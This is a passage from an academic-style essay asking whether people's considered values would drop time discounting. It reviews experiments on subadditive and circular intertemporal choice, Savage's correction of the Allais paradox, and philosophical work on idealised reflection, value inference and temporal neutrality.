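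But with this U and no discount, she prefers ten monthly payments of $60 to a single payment of $1,000, because the ten payments have a total value of 1,375. She gives up $400, although she could have banked the $1,000 and withdrawn $100 a month. Nobody is likely to endorse that choice on reflection. With U(x) = x + x²/1,000, which also accounts for the effect of amount, she makes the opposite mistake and prefers a single $1,000 to ten payments of $150. A linear U avoids both mistakes but does not account for the effect. We could keep the linear U and let the discount rate vary with the amount, but then no single rate describes her choices.

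People also tend to discount losses less than gains, although not every study finds this. For example, someone might be indifferent between receiving $100 in one month and $150 in four, but prefer paying $100 in one month to paying $150 in four. Doubling the weight of all losses in U cannot explain this, because it doubles both sides of the comparison. U has to curve differently for gains and losses. Suppose a gain of x adds √x to utility and a loss of x subtracts x/10. This can explain both choices, but it also implies that, with no discounting, the same person would turn down an interest-free loan of $400 and welcome one of $25. Receiving and repaying $400 changes their utility by 20 − 40 = −20, while receiving and repaying $25 changes it by 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

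Choices also depend on what a person expects. Scholten and Read compare a parcel that is due today but will arrive a week late with one that is due in a week but could come today. People want more compensation for the delay than they would pay for the earlier delivery, although the two possible dates are the same. Loewenstein and Prelec explain this by measuring gains and losses relative to what a person expected, so that a late parcel counts as a loss today. If the same U gave a person's considered values, those values would depend on which delivery date the shop announced first.

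### Dividing a delay

*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) reports three experiments in which people discounted more over a delay when it was divided into parts than when it was left whole. Read called this *subadditive discounting*. The effect was strong in all three experiments, and there was no evidence that people were more patient about later periods than earlier ones. Subadditive discounting can still make discounting look hyperbolic, as can any weak response to the length of a delay. *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (Read and Roelofsma, 2003) reports the same effect when people stated matching amounts instead of choosing between payments. Enke and colleagues later found the same pattern with both delays and mirrors.

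We saw that no discount function allows this if people value money in proportion to its amount. A different U does not help. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in six months, and also between $125 in six months and $160 in a year. Then

D(0) × U(100) = D(6) × U(125) = D(12) × U(160)

so she must also be indifferent between $100 now and $160 in a year. If she would accept $150 in a year instead of the $100, no combination of D and U describes her. The same holds for any number of parts. Unlike the effects of amount and sign, an effect of division in a chain like this one survives any change to U, because each U in the middle of the chain has the same value in both comparisons that include it.

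Scholten and Read found that the effect can also reverse. In a survey of 196 people, 60 per cent preferred $100 in 19 months to $118 in 22 months, but only 38 per cent preferred $100 in 16 months to $136 in 22. Many people who would not wait three months for an extra $18 would wait six months for an extra $36. But in a survey of 233 people about larger sums, the long wait counted for more than its parts. Sixty per cent would wait from month 12 to month 24 to receive $10,250 instead of $8,250, while only 48 per cent would wait from month 12 to month 36 to receive $10,250 instead of $6,250.

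Choices also depend on whether the question gives a payment's delay ("in 1 year") or its calendar date. Scholten and Read observe that when the question gives delays, people usually become more patient if researchers move both payments further into the future, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. When it gives calendar dates, this effect shrinks or disappears, and people also tend to discount less overall. A discount function depends on how far away a payment is, and U depends on what arrives. The delay and the payment are the same under either wording, so neither function explains the difference.

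### Comparing amounts with amounts and delays with delays

All discounting models assume that a person works out what each option is worth and then compares the results. She might instead compare the two amounts with each other and the two delays with each other.

Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, suggests a three-step procedure for choosing between two dated payments. First, a person takes a payment if it is both larger and earlier. Otherwise, if only the dates are so similar that the difference doesn't matter, she takes the larger payment, and if only the amounts are that similar, she takes the earlier one. If neither step decides, she uses some other criterion. She may find today and next year very different but ten years and eleven years much the same. She will then look like a hyperbolic discounter, even though she puts no weights on delay.

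To separate the two accounts, Rubinstein looked for choices in which an unimportant difference becomes important when repeated many times. In the autumn of 2002 he asked some students to choose between $467.00 on 16 June 2005 and $467.39 on 17 June 2005, and 46 per cent waited for the extra 39 cents. He asked other students to choose between $467.00 on 17 June 2004 and $607.07 on 17 June 2005, and 55 per cent waited. A hyperbolic discounter who won't wait the last day of that year for 39 cents should also refuse 39 cents for each earlier day, because she discounts the earlier days at least as steeply. For the whole year she should refuse any amount up to 365 × $0.39, or $142.35, but the students who waited accepted $140.07. Rubinstein calculated that the answers of 456 students would have favoured his account this strongly by chance about 3 per cent of the time. No student answered both questions,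 so this experiment cannot show that any one person was inconsistent.

Two other experiments found choices that no discount rate explains. In one, students chose between four payments of $1,000 spread over a year and four payments of $997, each a month earlier. Two weeks later they chose between a single $1,000 on 1 December and $997 on 1 November. A discounter who would give up $3 to bring the December payment forward should also give up $3 to bring forward each of the earlier payments. Of the 81 students who answered both questions, 19 contradicted this by taking the earlier money only when there was one payment. Another 6 took it only when there were four. In the other experiment, 20 of 81 students refused to wait an extra day for a new stereo in return for a $2 discount, but agreed to wait 60 days in return for $120.

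A fixed penalty for waiting would explain all three experiments, as well as the effects of amount and subadditive division, but a model with one D and one U does not allow the kind of penalty needed. Perhaps 39 cents or $2 is not worth the bother of a later date, while $120 is. But when both payments are in the future, as in the first two experiments, a penalty on every delayed payment would cancel out. It would have to apply only to the later payment, so the value of a payment would depend on what the person was comparing it with.

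Scholten and Read's *trade-off model* turns such comparisons into a formula. A person chooses the larger, later payment if its advantage in money outweighs its disadvantage in time:

Q_X(v(x_L) − v(x_S)) > Q_T(w(t_L) − w(t_S))

Here x_S and x_L are the smaller and larger amounts, t_S and t_L are their delays, v measures the value of money, and w measures how long a delay seems. Q_X and Q_T put the differences in value and perceived delay on a common scale, and can give small differences less than proportional weight.

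The model explains the effect of amount without an unusual U, because the difference between $1,000 and $1,500 is ten times the difference between $100 and $150. It also explains the effect of sign by giving all losses extra weight, a change that had no effect in the discounting models. The extra weight increases the difference between paying $100 and paying $150 but leaves the difference in time unchanged.

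Dividing a delay into shorter intervals can change people's choices because they give small differences disproportionately little weight. Suppose someone counts each month of waiting as 4 points and each dollar as 1, but counts each dollar as only half a point when the amounts differ by less than $20. Between $100 in 16 months and $118 in 19, she compares 12 points for time with 9 for money and takes the $100. Between $118 in 19 months and $136 in 22, the points are the same, so she takes the $118. But between $100 in 16 months and $136 in 22, she compares 24 points for time with 36 for money and waits for the $136, so her choices are circular.

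If people underweight small differences in time instead, the circle runs in the opposite direction. Scholten and Read therefore predicted that its direction would depend on the amounts. They tested this by offering 205 people choices between waits of one to four weeks, once for about $26 to $31 and once for about $510 to $590. With the large amounts, 44 people gave a whole wait more weight than its parts combined, and 17 gave it less. With the small amounts, 25 gave it more and 29 gave it less. No discount function predicts circles in either direction.

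### What defenders of discounting can say

Rubinstein concedes that hyperbolic discounting is convenient for analysis and captures the special treatment people give the present. But his own procedure does not specify which amounts or dates count as similar, or what people do when the first two steps fail to settle the choice, so it can accommodate many choices after the fact. The trade-off model is more exact, but it has four adjustable functions, while the discounted utility model has two.

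The same survey also provides some support for discounting. About three-quarters of the 205 people made no circular choices, with either the small or the large amounts. A single ranking could describe their answers, although some may have taken the later payment every time.

In earlier work, Scholten and Read tried a compromise, in which people discount by the interval between two payments as well as by how far off they are. This can account for an effect of dividing the interval, but not for one whose direction changes with the amounts. It also gives up the feature most essential to the discounting hypothesis, because a payment's discounted value now depends on what the person is comparing it with.

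A defender can also argue that these questions lead people to compare numbers, whereas the pigeons and the people who postponed the Greek letters were not comparing sums of money. Rubinstein doubts that animal behavior reveals much about human choices, since an animal does not understand its choice as a person does. Still, discounting could describe how people respond to pleasures and pains even if they use rules of thumb to answer questions about sums of money paid at different dates.

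If people do use such rules, removing the discount still gives an answer in the simplest cases. When someone chooses between two dated sums, ignoring the delays leaves only the amounts to compare, so the larger sum wins, as it does under f(0, U). But we know that without observing anyone's choices, because it follows from preferring more money to less. To learn whether the saver would on reflection prefer one expensive kitchen or several cheaper holidays, we need to know how much each is worth to her. We can use a discounted utility function to infer that from her choices only if she assigns each option a value of its own.

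## What people change when they reconsider their choices

People who contradict themselves in an experiment usually never find out. If somebody showed them both answers, they might change one, and the answers they kept would be a better guide to their considered values. The statistician Leonard Savage once changed one of his own answers after noticing such a contradiction, though his choices were about risk rather than time.

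### How Savage corrected himself

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Savage presented a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. In the dollar version that Savage later published, the first choice was between $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The second was between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4). Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4.

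Nobody who maximises expected utility can choose both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing Gamble 1 means that 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × U($2,500,000), and choosing Gamble 4 means that it is smaller.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage explains that he reconsidered his choices by imagining a 100-ticket lottery that could produce all four gambles.

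| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he ignored them. Both choices then came down to whether he would rather have $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". His reasoning relies on the *sure-thing principle*, which says that you should prefer an option now if you would prefer it supposing that an event happens and be indifferent supposing that it doesn't.

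Savage admitted that he still found Gamble 4 attractive. He could have satisfied the principle by keeping it and giving up Gamble 1 instead. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, ask why he did not do this. They find no mistake behind his original choice of Gamble 4, since he understood the odds and the prizes and did not act against his better judgement. They answer that he approved of the table as a way of looking at the gambles, which is unsurprising because his own theory uses such tables. A different table would have suited Allais better. If Gamble 3 wins on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 on tickets 12 to 21, the odds are the same, but the choice no longer looks like the one between Gambles 1 and 2.

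Savage's other example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the increase in the total seems small. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and he decides against it. Savage calls the temptation an error. But the man could equally have concluded that he is too stingy when he considers radios on their own, and Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never explains why one comparison is right and the other wrong.

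### Theories of ideal reflection

Savage changed a choice to fit a principle, but he was also willing to keep a choice that conflicted with one. He thought that anyone who tentatively accepts a theory should study the cases where it seems to give the wrong answer, and decide in each whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. John Rawls describes a similar process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We revise principles that conflict with judgements we are sure of, and judgements that conflict with principles we find convincing, until the two agree, a state Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*.

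In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, the blogger Yvain describes Bob, who thinks a homeless man who stole $1,000 should get ten years in prison. Later, after forgetting that answer, Bob says a fund manager who stole $1,000,000 should get five years. If he sees both answers together, he will probably decide that he was prejudiced and change them, because he endorses equal treatment more strongly than either sentence. However, one reader had pictured the homeless man threatening a cashier with a gun and the fund manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob had pictured the same crimes, his answers might have been consistent.

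Other philosophers have asked what a person would want if she were better informed as well as more consistent. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly bringing all the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton (1986) imagines a fully informed version of the person and asks what that version would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead. A related idea, Yudkowsky's *extrapolated volition*, came up in the online discussion that produced the discounting hypothesis. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

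Nobody has completed such a process, so these theories can only predict where it would lead. But experiments can show what people do in its first few minutes.

### Showing people their own contradictions

Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave Allais's two choices to 29 people, 59 per cent of whom chose Allais's pattern, as Savage had at lunch. Those who chose the pattern then read an argument for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, and the others read an argument for Allais's pattern by a fictional Dr A. When they chose again, most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) that later researchers confirmed the result with real payments.

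People were more willing to change in an experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022). The researchers first asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, which principles should govern their choices between lotteries. Anyone who accepted a principle agreed to let the experimenters use it to make a choice for them, possibly with real money at stake. On average, people accepted about 85 per cent of the standard principles but only about 10 per cent of some absurd ones, such as preferring C to A because one prefers A to B and B to C.

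The participants then chose between lotteries. They violated principles they had accepted 30 per cent of the time, about as often as principles they had not accepted (24 per cent). Finally, they saw each conflict between a choice and a principle they had accepted, and could change the choice, drop the principle, or leave both unchanged.

| Principle | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the principle | Kept both |
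|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way whenever the same options come up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same favourite when another option is withdrawn | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep the same choice when a part that both lotteries share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same choice when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
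| Choose a lottery that is at least as likely to beat every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices and were still inconsistent. Allais's choices violate the principle about shared parts, since Gambles 1 and 2 share an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and Gambles 3 and 4 share an 89 per cent chance of nothing. People followed Savage's example in only 12 of the 22 conflicts over this principle.

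Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes by people's own standards, which is probably an overestimate because some people seem to have changed their choices just to follow a rule. When their choices conflicted with an absurd principle they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it 20 per cent of the time. In a shorter online experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the principle, and those who did so acted very quickly. We would not expect this if careful thought had produced the changes, though perhaps the correct answer was obvious once people saw the conflict. Some of the people who kept both the principle and the conflicting choices may have been tired. The share of conflicts people left alone rose from 31 per cent at their first opportunity to 40 per cent at their last, although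 this difference could be due to chance.

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd principles had made the standard ones look better by comparison, so they left the absurd ones out. They also let people revise all the choices related to a principle together, including those that did not conflict with it, and showed them what both lotteries would pay in each event. Seeing the payments for each event can give someone a reason to violate a principle. One of their lotteries offers a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9, while the alternative offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9. But in one event, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the better lottery pays nothing and the alternative pays €30. A person who dreads the regret she would feel in that event might choose the worse lottery on purpose. In an earlier experiment with the same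 odds and smaller prizes, 42 per cent of people chose the worse lottery.

A violation counted as intentional if the person kept her choices and did not endorse the principle in the end, and as a mistake if she changed her choices and did endorse it. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations that could be classified were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every principle except the one about choosing the better lottery. So people's willingness to correct themselves depends a good deal on how the options are presented, as it did for Savage when he drew up his table.

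### Reconsidering choices about time

Few experimenters have let people reconcile their choices about the near and distant future in this way. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that others could use their method to test the principle of stationarity. In *Who accepts the stationarity principle?*, Humphrey and Meickmann (2022) tested stationarity with a method like Slovic and Tversky's and found similar results.

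Frederick and colleagues would have expected this. They claim that people who depart from the discounted utility model do not regard their choices as errors, because they do not think their choices should satisfy the model's assumptions. That seems right about stationarity. Even *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* (2023), which tries to derive stationarity from other premises, concedes that the assumption has little intuitive appeal of its own. The claim is less plausible for circular choices, because people in the lottery experiment changed their choices in two-thirds of such cases.

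Other evidence comes from people who had time to think. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, paid 122 online workers $20 to finish tasks over two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off until the second period usually meant doing more of them in total. Some workers divided up the tasks as soon as they heard the terms. Others had to wait an hour after hearing the terms before choosing, and they assigned 17 per cent more tasks to the first period. The share who did all their tasks in the first period was 46 per cent without the wait and 73 per cent with it.

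People who waited an hour before hearing the terms chose much as people did without any wait, so the hour itself did not cause the shift towards early work. Another group divided the same two later periods in advance and shifted only 40 per cent as much, so those who had thought about the choice were not just following a plan they had made at the start. People who had thought about the choice and were about to start work were more patient than those who planned in advance, even though the long-run criterion favours choices made in advance over those made when work is about to start.

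The effect was similar, at 14 per cent, in a laboratory version of the experiment. Imas and colleagues also gave customers of a grocery shop in the Democratic Republic of Congo coupons for a bag of flour. Each coupon gained a bag for every day the customer kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could redeem the coupon on the day they received it, 25 per cent took the single bag at the first opportunity, compared with 9 per cent of those who had to wait a day for it to become valid.

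These results support the discounting hypothesis in one way, since thinking made people more patient about the near future. But their discount may not have been shrinking towards zero, because they may also have become less patient about the far future, like the people who paid more attention to delay in Ebert and Prelec's experiments. That change would not show up in experiments lasting a few hours or days. People may also have forecast more accurately after thinking about the tasks, as Gabaix and Laibson would predict. Each person chose under only one condition, so we do not know whether those who chose immediately would have agreed that they had made a mistake.

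Ainslie (2015) defines an error as a preference that people change after thinking about it. He thinks that many famous anomalies are errors by this definition, and that most of the others come from bargains that people strike with their future selves. Suppose a professor wins $300 betting on football, and a friend suggests that he invest it to raise his lifetime income by $20 a year. He would rather spend it celebrating, though he would never spend $300 of his salary that way. A utility function defined over amounts and dates cannot represent this difference. But the professor could defend treating the two sums differently even after thinking about it, because spending a rare windfall sets no precedent for how he treats his salary.

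Such a bargain can also make a hyperbolic discounter patient. With the weights 1/(1 + 0.2t) from the earlier example, she takes 10 units now over 15 in five days. But suppose the same choice comes up every ten days, and she sees today's choice as also deciding the next seven. Taking the 10 every time is then worth a discounted total of 20.2, and waiting every time is worth 20.4, so she waits, even though her discount function has not changed. If Ainslie is right, people who reflect may learn to manage their discounting without getting rid of it.

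### Two ways to become consistent

Suppose that reflection leads someone to accept stationarity. Today she prefers 15 units in fifteen days to 10 units in ten days, but she prefers 10 units now to 15 units in five days. Both choices are about whether to wait five extra days for 5 more units, so by her own principle she must change one of these preferences. She becomes patient if she changes the preference about the immediate reward, and impatient if she changes the one about the later rewards. An exponential discount below about 7.8 per cent a day would make her wait in both cases, and a higher one would make her take the 10 units in both. Her preferences are coherent either way, so coherence gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

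Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about circular choices. Someone who makes them has to give up at least one, but we can't tell which just from knowing that they form a circle.

She might give up whichever preference she holds less strongly, as Bob did. With the hyperbolic weights, the 10 units now are worth 2.5 more to her than the 15 in five days, while the 15 in fifteen days are worth only 0.42 more than the 10 in ten. By that test she should become impatient. But her preference about today is stronger only because she could have the 10 units at once. If she asks what she should do on day 100, when she could take 10 units immediately or 15 five days later, she prefers to wait, and she gives the same answer about every later day. So her conclusion may depend on whether she first thinks about today or about the rest of her life.

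She could also reject stationarity and keep both preferences. If she attaches her weights to calendar dates, she will never abandon a plan, even though she is impatient this week and patient next week. She could therefore stop at any of three positions and find nothing left to correct. Rawls left open whether reflective equilibrium is unique. He thought that where we end up might depend on the judgements we begin with or the course our reflection takes.

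The waiting-period experiments suggest that people move towards patience more often than away from it. But the participants all reflected in much the same way, by spending an hour or a day thinking about a choice they were about to make. The results do not show whether other ways of reflecting would have had the same effect.

### Whether more information would decide

More facts might give her a reason to prefer one solution. They would if she had misjudged how much she would enjoy the larger reward, but in this example she already knows how much well-being each option brings. She still does not know how she would feel about a patient or an impatient life after coming to know both thoroughly.

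David Sobel (1994) doubts that anyone could be informed about lives in this way. To compare lives, a person would need to know what living each one is like, but the experience of some lives depends on not knowing about the others. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who does not know what other ways of living society offers. Someone who remembers many other lives cannot experience the Amish person's life as he does. If she forgot them first, she would have to recover the memories before comparing the lives, and it is unclear whether she would then still appreciate his life as he did while living it.

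Connie Rosati (1995) objects that becoming fully informed could change a person so much that her opinion would no longer have authority for the person she was before. A cautious woman might have to become less cautious to appreciate the pleasure of acting on impulse. If she then recommended spending more on holidays and less on kitchens, her former self could reasonably ask why she should care what this other woman wants.

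A defender of these theories can answer that most decisions need much less information. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, not about every life he could lead. In Railton's version, the informed person also chooses on behalf of the actual one, so the two need not share tastes. Rosati herself later proposed restoring the lost authority by counting only the kinds of reflection that the actual person, thinking roughly as well as she ordinarily can, would accept as a guide.

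These replies work better when someone is judging a single purchase than when she is judging her discount. The saver can find out what a kitchen and a holiday are like without changing much. But her discount affects nearly every decision she makes, so to judge it she has to compare whole lives, and Sobel's objection is strongest against such comparisons. If the cautious woman accepts only the kinds of reflection that seem sensible to a cautious person, she may end up cautious for that reason alone.

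In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues that idealisation cannot provide an authoritative standard of value without strong assumptions about where people would end up. There are many ways to idealise a person, which differ, for example, in the order in which she learns the facts and in how much she may change along the way. If they lead to different values, she needs some way to choose between them. She cannot settle this by asking an idealised version of herself, because she would first have to decide which version to ask, so at some point she has to decide for herself what to care about.

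One answer is that this matters only where the procedures disagree. Almost any informed version of Lonnie would tell him to skip the milk. Carlsmith also thinks imagined ideal selves can give useful advice, even if they have no final authority. But the procedures are quite likely to disagree about the woman deciding between 10 units now and 15 in five days, because she can remove the contradiction in either direction.

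### If considered values are not unique

If a person could reach several sets of considered values, the claim that f(0, U) approximates them might mean that all of them have a discount near zero, or only that at least one does. The first interpretation would be false of anyone who could become consistently impatient through reflection. The second is more likely to be true but much less useful, because it gives us no more reason to represent her by f(0, U) than by the ranking she would have reached by becoming impatient.

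Part of the hypothesis still holds if all her possible endpoints have the same U and differ only in the discount. One function can then represent everything, with a range of discounts for considered values and some further discount for everyday ones. Suppose one way of reflecting would leave her with no discount and another with a discount of 10 per cent a day. A benefit delayed by five days then keeps either its full weight or 59 per cent of it. Offered 10 units now or a larger amount in five days, she would wait at both endpoints if the larger amount were above about 16.9. If it were between 10 and 16.9, she would wait only at the endpoint with no discount. We could follow Bernheim and Rangel's approach to conflicting choices and call an option better only if it ranks higher at every endpoint. She would then have no considered preference between the 10 and the 15, although f(0, U) ranks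 the 15 higher.

If the endpoints of reflection also differ in U, changing the discount can't turn one into the other. For example, the same person might decide on reflection to center her life on her family, or she might decide to center it on her work. Removing the discount from her everyday choices could recover the values behind at most one of these decisions.

Observing people's choices may also not be enough to learn their considered values. Two women might make identical choices every day, yet reflection would make one patient and the other impatient, perhaps only because they would start with different questions. An observer who fits a discount to their choices and then sets it to zero will attribute the same values to both, and will be wrong about at least one. This method can be right about both only if people who reflect have some reason to stop discounting beyond the wish to be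 consistent.

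## Whether reflection leads to no discounting at all

Many philosophers think a delay by itself is no reason to care less about a benefit. If they are right, people have a reason to stop discounting that doesn't depend on consistency, but it applies only to pure time preference. An observer who wants to remove someone's discount must therefore first find out how much of it is pure time preference.

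### Two investors who make the same trades

A reader of PhilGoetz's post described investors who use the market rate of return to compare gains at different dates. They may value later gains less, at a rate that happens to match the market's. Or they may care about something they will buy in the distant future and prefer early money because it has longer to grow.

Suppose a bank pays 5 per cent a year. Anna's well-being is proportional to what she spends, and she gives her well-being in each year 1/1.05 times the weight of the year before. Beth's only aim is to pay for a hospital wing in twenty years. Both are indifferent between £100 now and £105 in a year, Anna because the two sums have the same discounted value, and Beth because either sum will have grown to £265 by the time she pays for the wing.

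An observer would fit a discount of 5 per cent to both women's trades. Setting this discount to zero would give Anna equal concern for every year, which the discounting hypothesis predicts she would endorse. But it would make Beth indifferent between £100 now and £100 next year, even though the later sum would grow to only £253. She would not endorse that on reflection, because she had no pure time preference to remove.

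The observer could tell them apart if the bank's rate fell to 2 per cent. Anna would spend her money at once, because the weight she gives to later spending would fall faster than the money grew. Beth would go on saving, because her discount is instrumental and depends on the bank's rate. The same reader suspected that people easily mistake instrumental values for things they value in themselves. After thirty years of judging every purchase by the bank's rate, Beth might sincerely say that later things matter less to her.

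This test works only because we assumed that both women pursue their goals without error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal someone's values. They model a person as a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. Even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because her planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

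Preferring simple explanations may not exclude such explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd ones are among the simplest. For example, she might want nothing at all, or she might always choose the action that is worst by her own values. They also argue that for any sensible account of her values and biases, an account that reverses both is about equally simple. This part of their argument is less formal, since an explanation's simplicity depends on the language we write it in.

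The saver's choices fit two explanations that are much less absurd. She may value all years equally but have a planner that gives later years too little weight, or she may value later years less and have a planner that works perfectly. This is the old question of whether her discount is a parameter or a value, and observing more of her choices will not answer it. We could ask her, but then we would have to assume that her answers describe her values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The discounting hypothesis relies on the assumption that a pure discount is an error, at least by the standards a person would accept on reflection.

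### The case for equal weights

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) traces criticism of discounting back to Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Socrates compares choosing between pleasures to weighing near and distant ones together on a scale, where only their size matters. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher, also denied that we should care more about one moment than another just because it comes first. Ramsey made the point about generations in 1928, calling discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination (quoted in Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020, *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*).

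Philosophers call this position *temporal neutrality*. The main argument for it starts from the premise that a rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give her no reason to prefer one thing to another. If a difference in timing alone is arbitrary, she should not prefer one pleasure to another just because it comes sooner.

Podgorski illustrates the appeal of the premise with Garfield, a man adapted from an example of Derek Parfit's. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. Something seems wrong with him even though he is consistent. He attaches his weights to dates, so he never reverses his plans.

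But many philosophers reject the premise. David Hume held that a desire is irrational only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose the wrong means. By that standard, Garfield is peculiar but not irrational. And if getting what we want is part of what is good for us, his desire gives him a reason to prefer Tuesday.

The discounting hypothesis requires only that discounters would give up the discount on reflection, not that they are irrational. Someone who thinks her preferences need reasons would probably give it up. But another person might think it over, find that she simply wants her pleasures soon, and see nothing to correct.

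Yudkowsky appeals to examples instead. He calculates that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, sparing one person from torture today would justify torturing 168 people a century later. (He takes 5 per cent off the remaining weight each year, so after 100 years the weight is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 1/169.) Applying the same rate backwards, he finds that a discounter in 2008 should burn more than 1.2 billion people to save Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

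The first example is a good reason not to discount other people's suffering at 5 per cent. The second is weaker, because somebody can discount the future without giving extra weight to the past. Neither has much bearing on a person's own pleasures. A woman who would rather have a small dessert tonight than a larger one next month makes no one else worse off. If she would stand by that preference but reject any discount on other people's lives, no single value of p represents her considered values.

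Temporal neutrality also has an awkward consequence for the past. In another of Podgorski's examples, again based on Parfit's, Dolores wakes up in hospital on a Tuesday. She either had two hours of painful surgery on Monday, which she has forgotten, or will have one hour of equally painful surgery on Wednesday. Most people think she should hope she had the surgery on Monday. On Sunday, though, she would have preferred the single hour on Wednesday if she didn't discount the future.

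Her preference between the two histories has therefore reversed, even though she gives every future date equal weight. The reversal cannot affect her choices, since she cannot change the past, but it means that summing from today onwards can rank histories differently from summing over her whole life. If timing never matters in itself, Dolores's hope is a mistake. Anyone who endorses the hope on reflection must accept that timing sometimes does matter, and can then hardly reject a discount merely because it depends on timing.

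### What consistency leaves open

Most economists do not think rationality requires temporal neutrality. In *Present Bias and Time Preference*, their reply to Caplan, Rizzo and Whitman say that very few economists share his view that all pure discounting is irrational. Economists usually treat inconsistent discount rates as the sign of irrationality and do not object to a rate above zero.

Rizzo and Whitman also doubt that anyone has a pure discount rate. People choose between particular meals, films and evenings with friends, not between amounts of utility, and nobody can measure their impatience separately from their uncertainty or the chance that their tastes will change. If there is no such rate, the hypothesis has no p to set to zero. But a pure rate could exist even if nobody can measure it, just as Anna and Beth have different values even if no experiment could detect the difference.

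*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes clear that a consistent person need not have a discount rate of zero. It distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. If a person's ranking doesn't depend on whether an event is past, present or future, she is time consistent. If it doesn't depend on calendar dates, she is time invariant. If she is both, Halevy's theorem implies that she is also stationary, so any discounting must be exponential. But the rate could still be 0, 5 or 50 per cent, or even negative.

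To reach a discount rate of zero, the paper adds a stricter requirement. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer the red car if it would arrive in a hundred years and the blue one today, leaving aside practical matters such as whether she could still drive. The paper's formula for this requirement is too weak because it compares only outcomes that arrive at the same time. Someone who discounts but has a fixed U also ranks those outcomes the same way at every date, so she satisfies the formula. The car example does rule out positive discounting, since anyone with a positive discount rate would choose the blue car if the red one came late enough. But the paper concedes that reaching zero probably means giving up Hume's view of preferences.

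Even the case for an exponential discount is in dispute. We saw that a person with non-exponential weights may pay twice to end up where she started, but only if she is also time invariant. Arif Ahmed argues that she should be time invariant, because how long she has already lived doesn't affect how much she should care about her future. Podgorski replies that a change in her patience may be permissible even if nothing requires it. People who come to care more about family than career are not usually irrational, although someone could exploit that change of preference in the same way.

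He suggests a better version of the argument, about what a person can endorse at a single moment. Perhaps anyone who discounts now must endorse having the same attitude later. A hyperbolic discounter would then endorse a pattern of preferences that can make her pay for nothing. This argument comes close to what considered values require, since they also depend on what she can endorse.

Podgorski sees a difficulty with the idea that reflection leads to no discounting at all. Suppose a woman gives extra weight to today and equal weight to every later day. Given what she wants now, she should hope that in a year's time she will be neutral between days, rather than favour whatever day it is then. She can therefore reject her future bias towards the present while keeping today's. If reflection leaves her there, f(0, U) represents what she wants for every day except the one on which she is reflecting.

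### Caring less about a distant self

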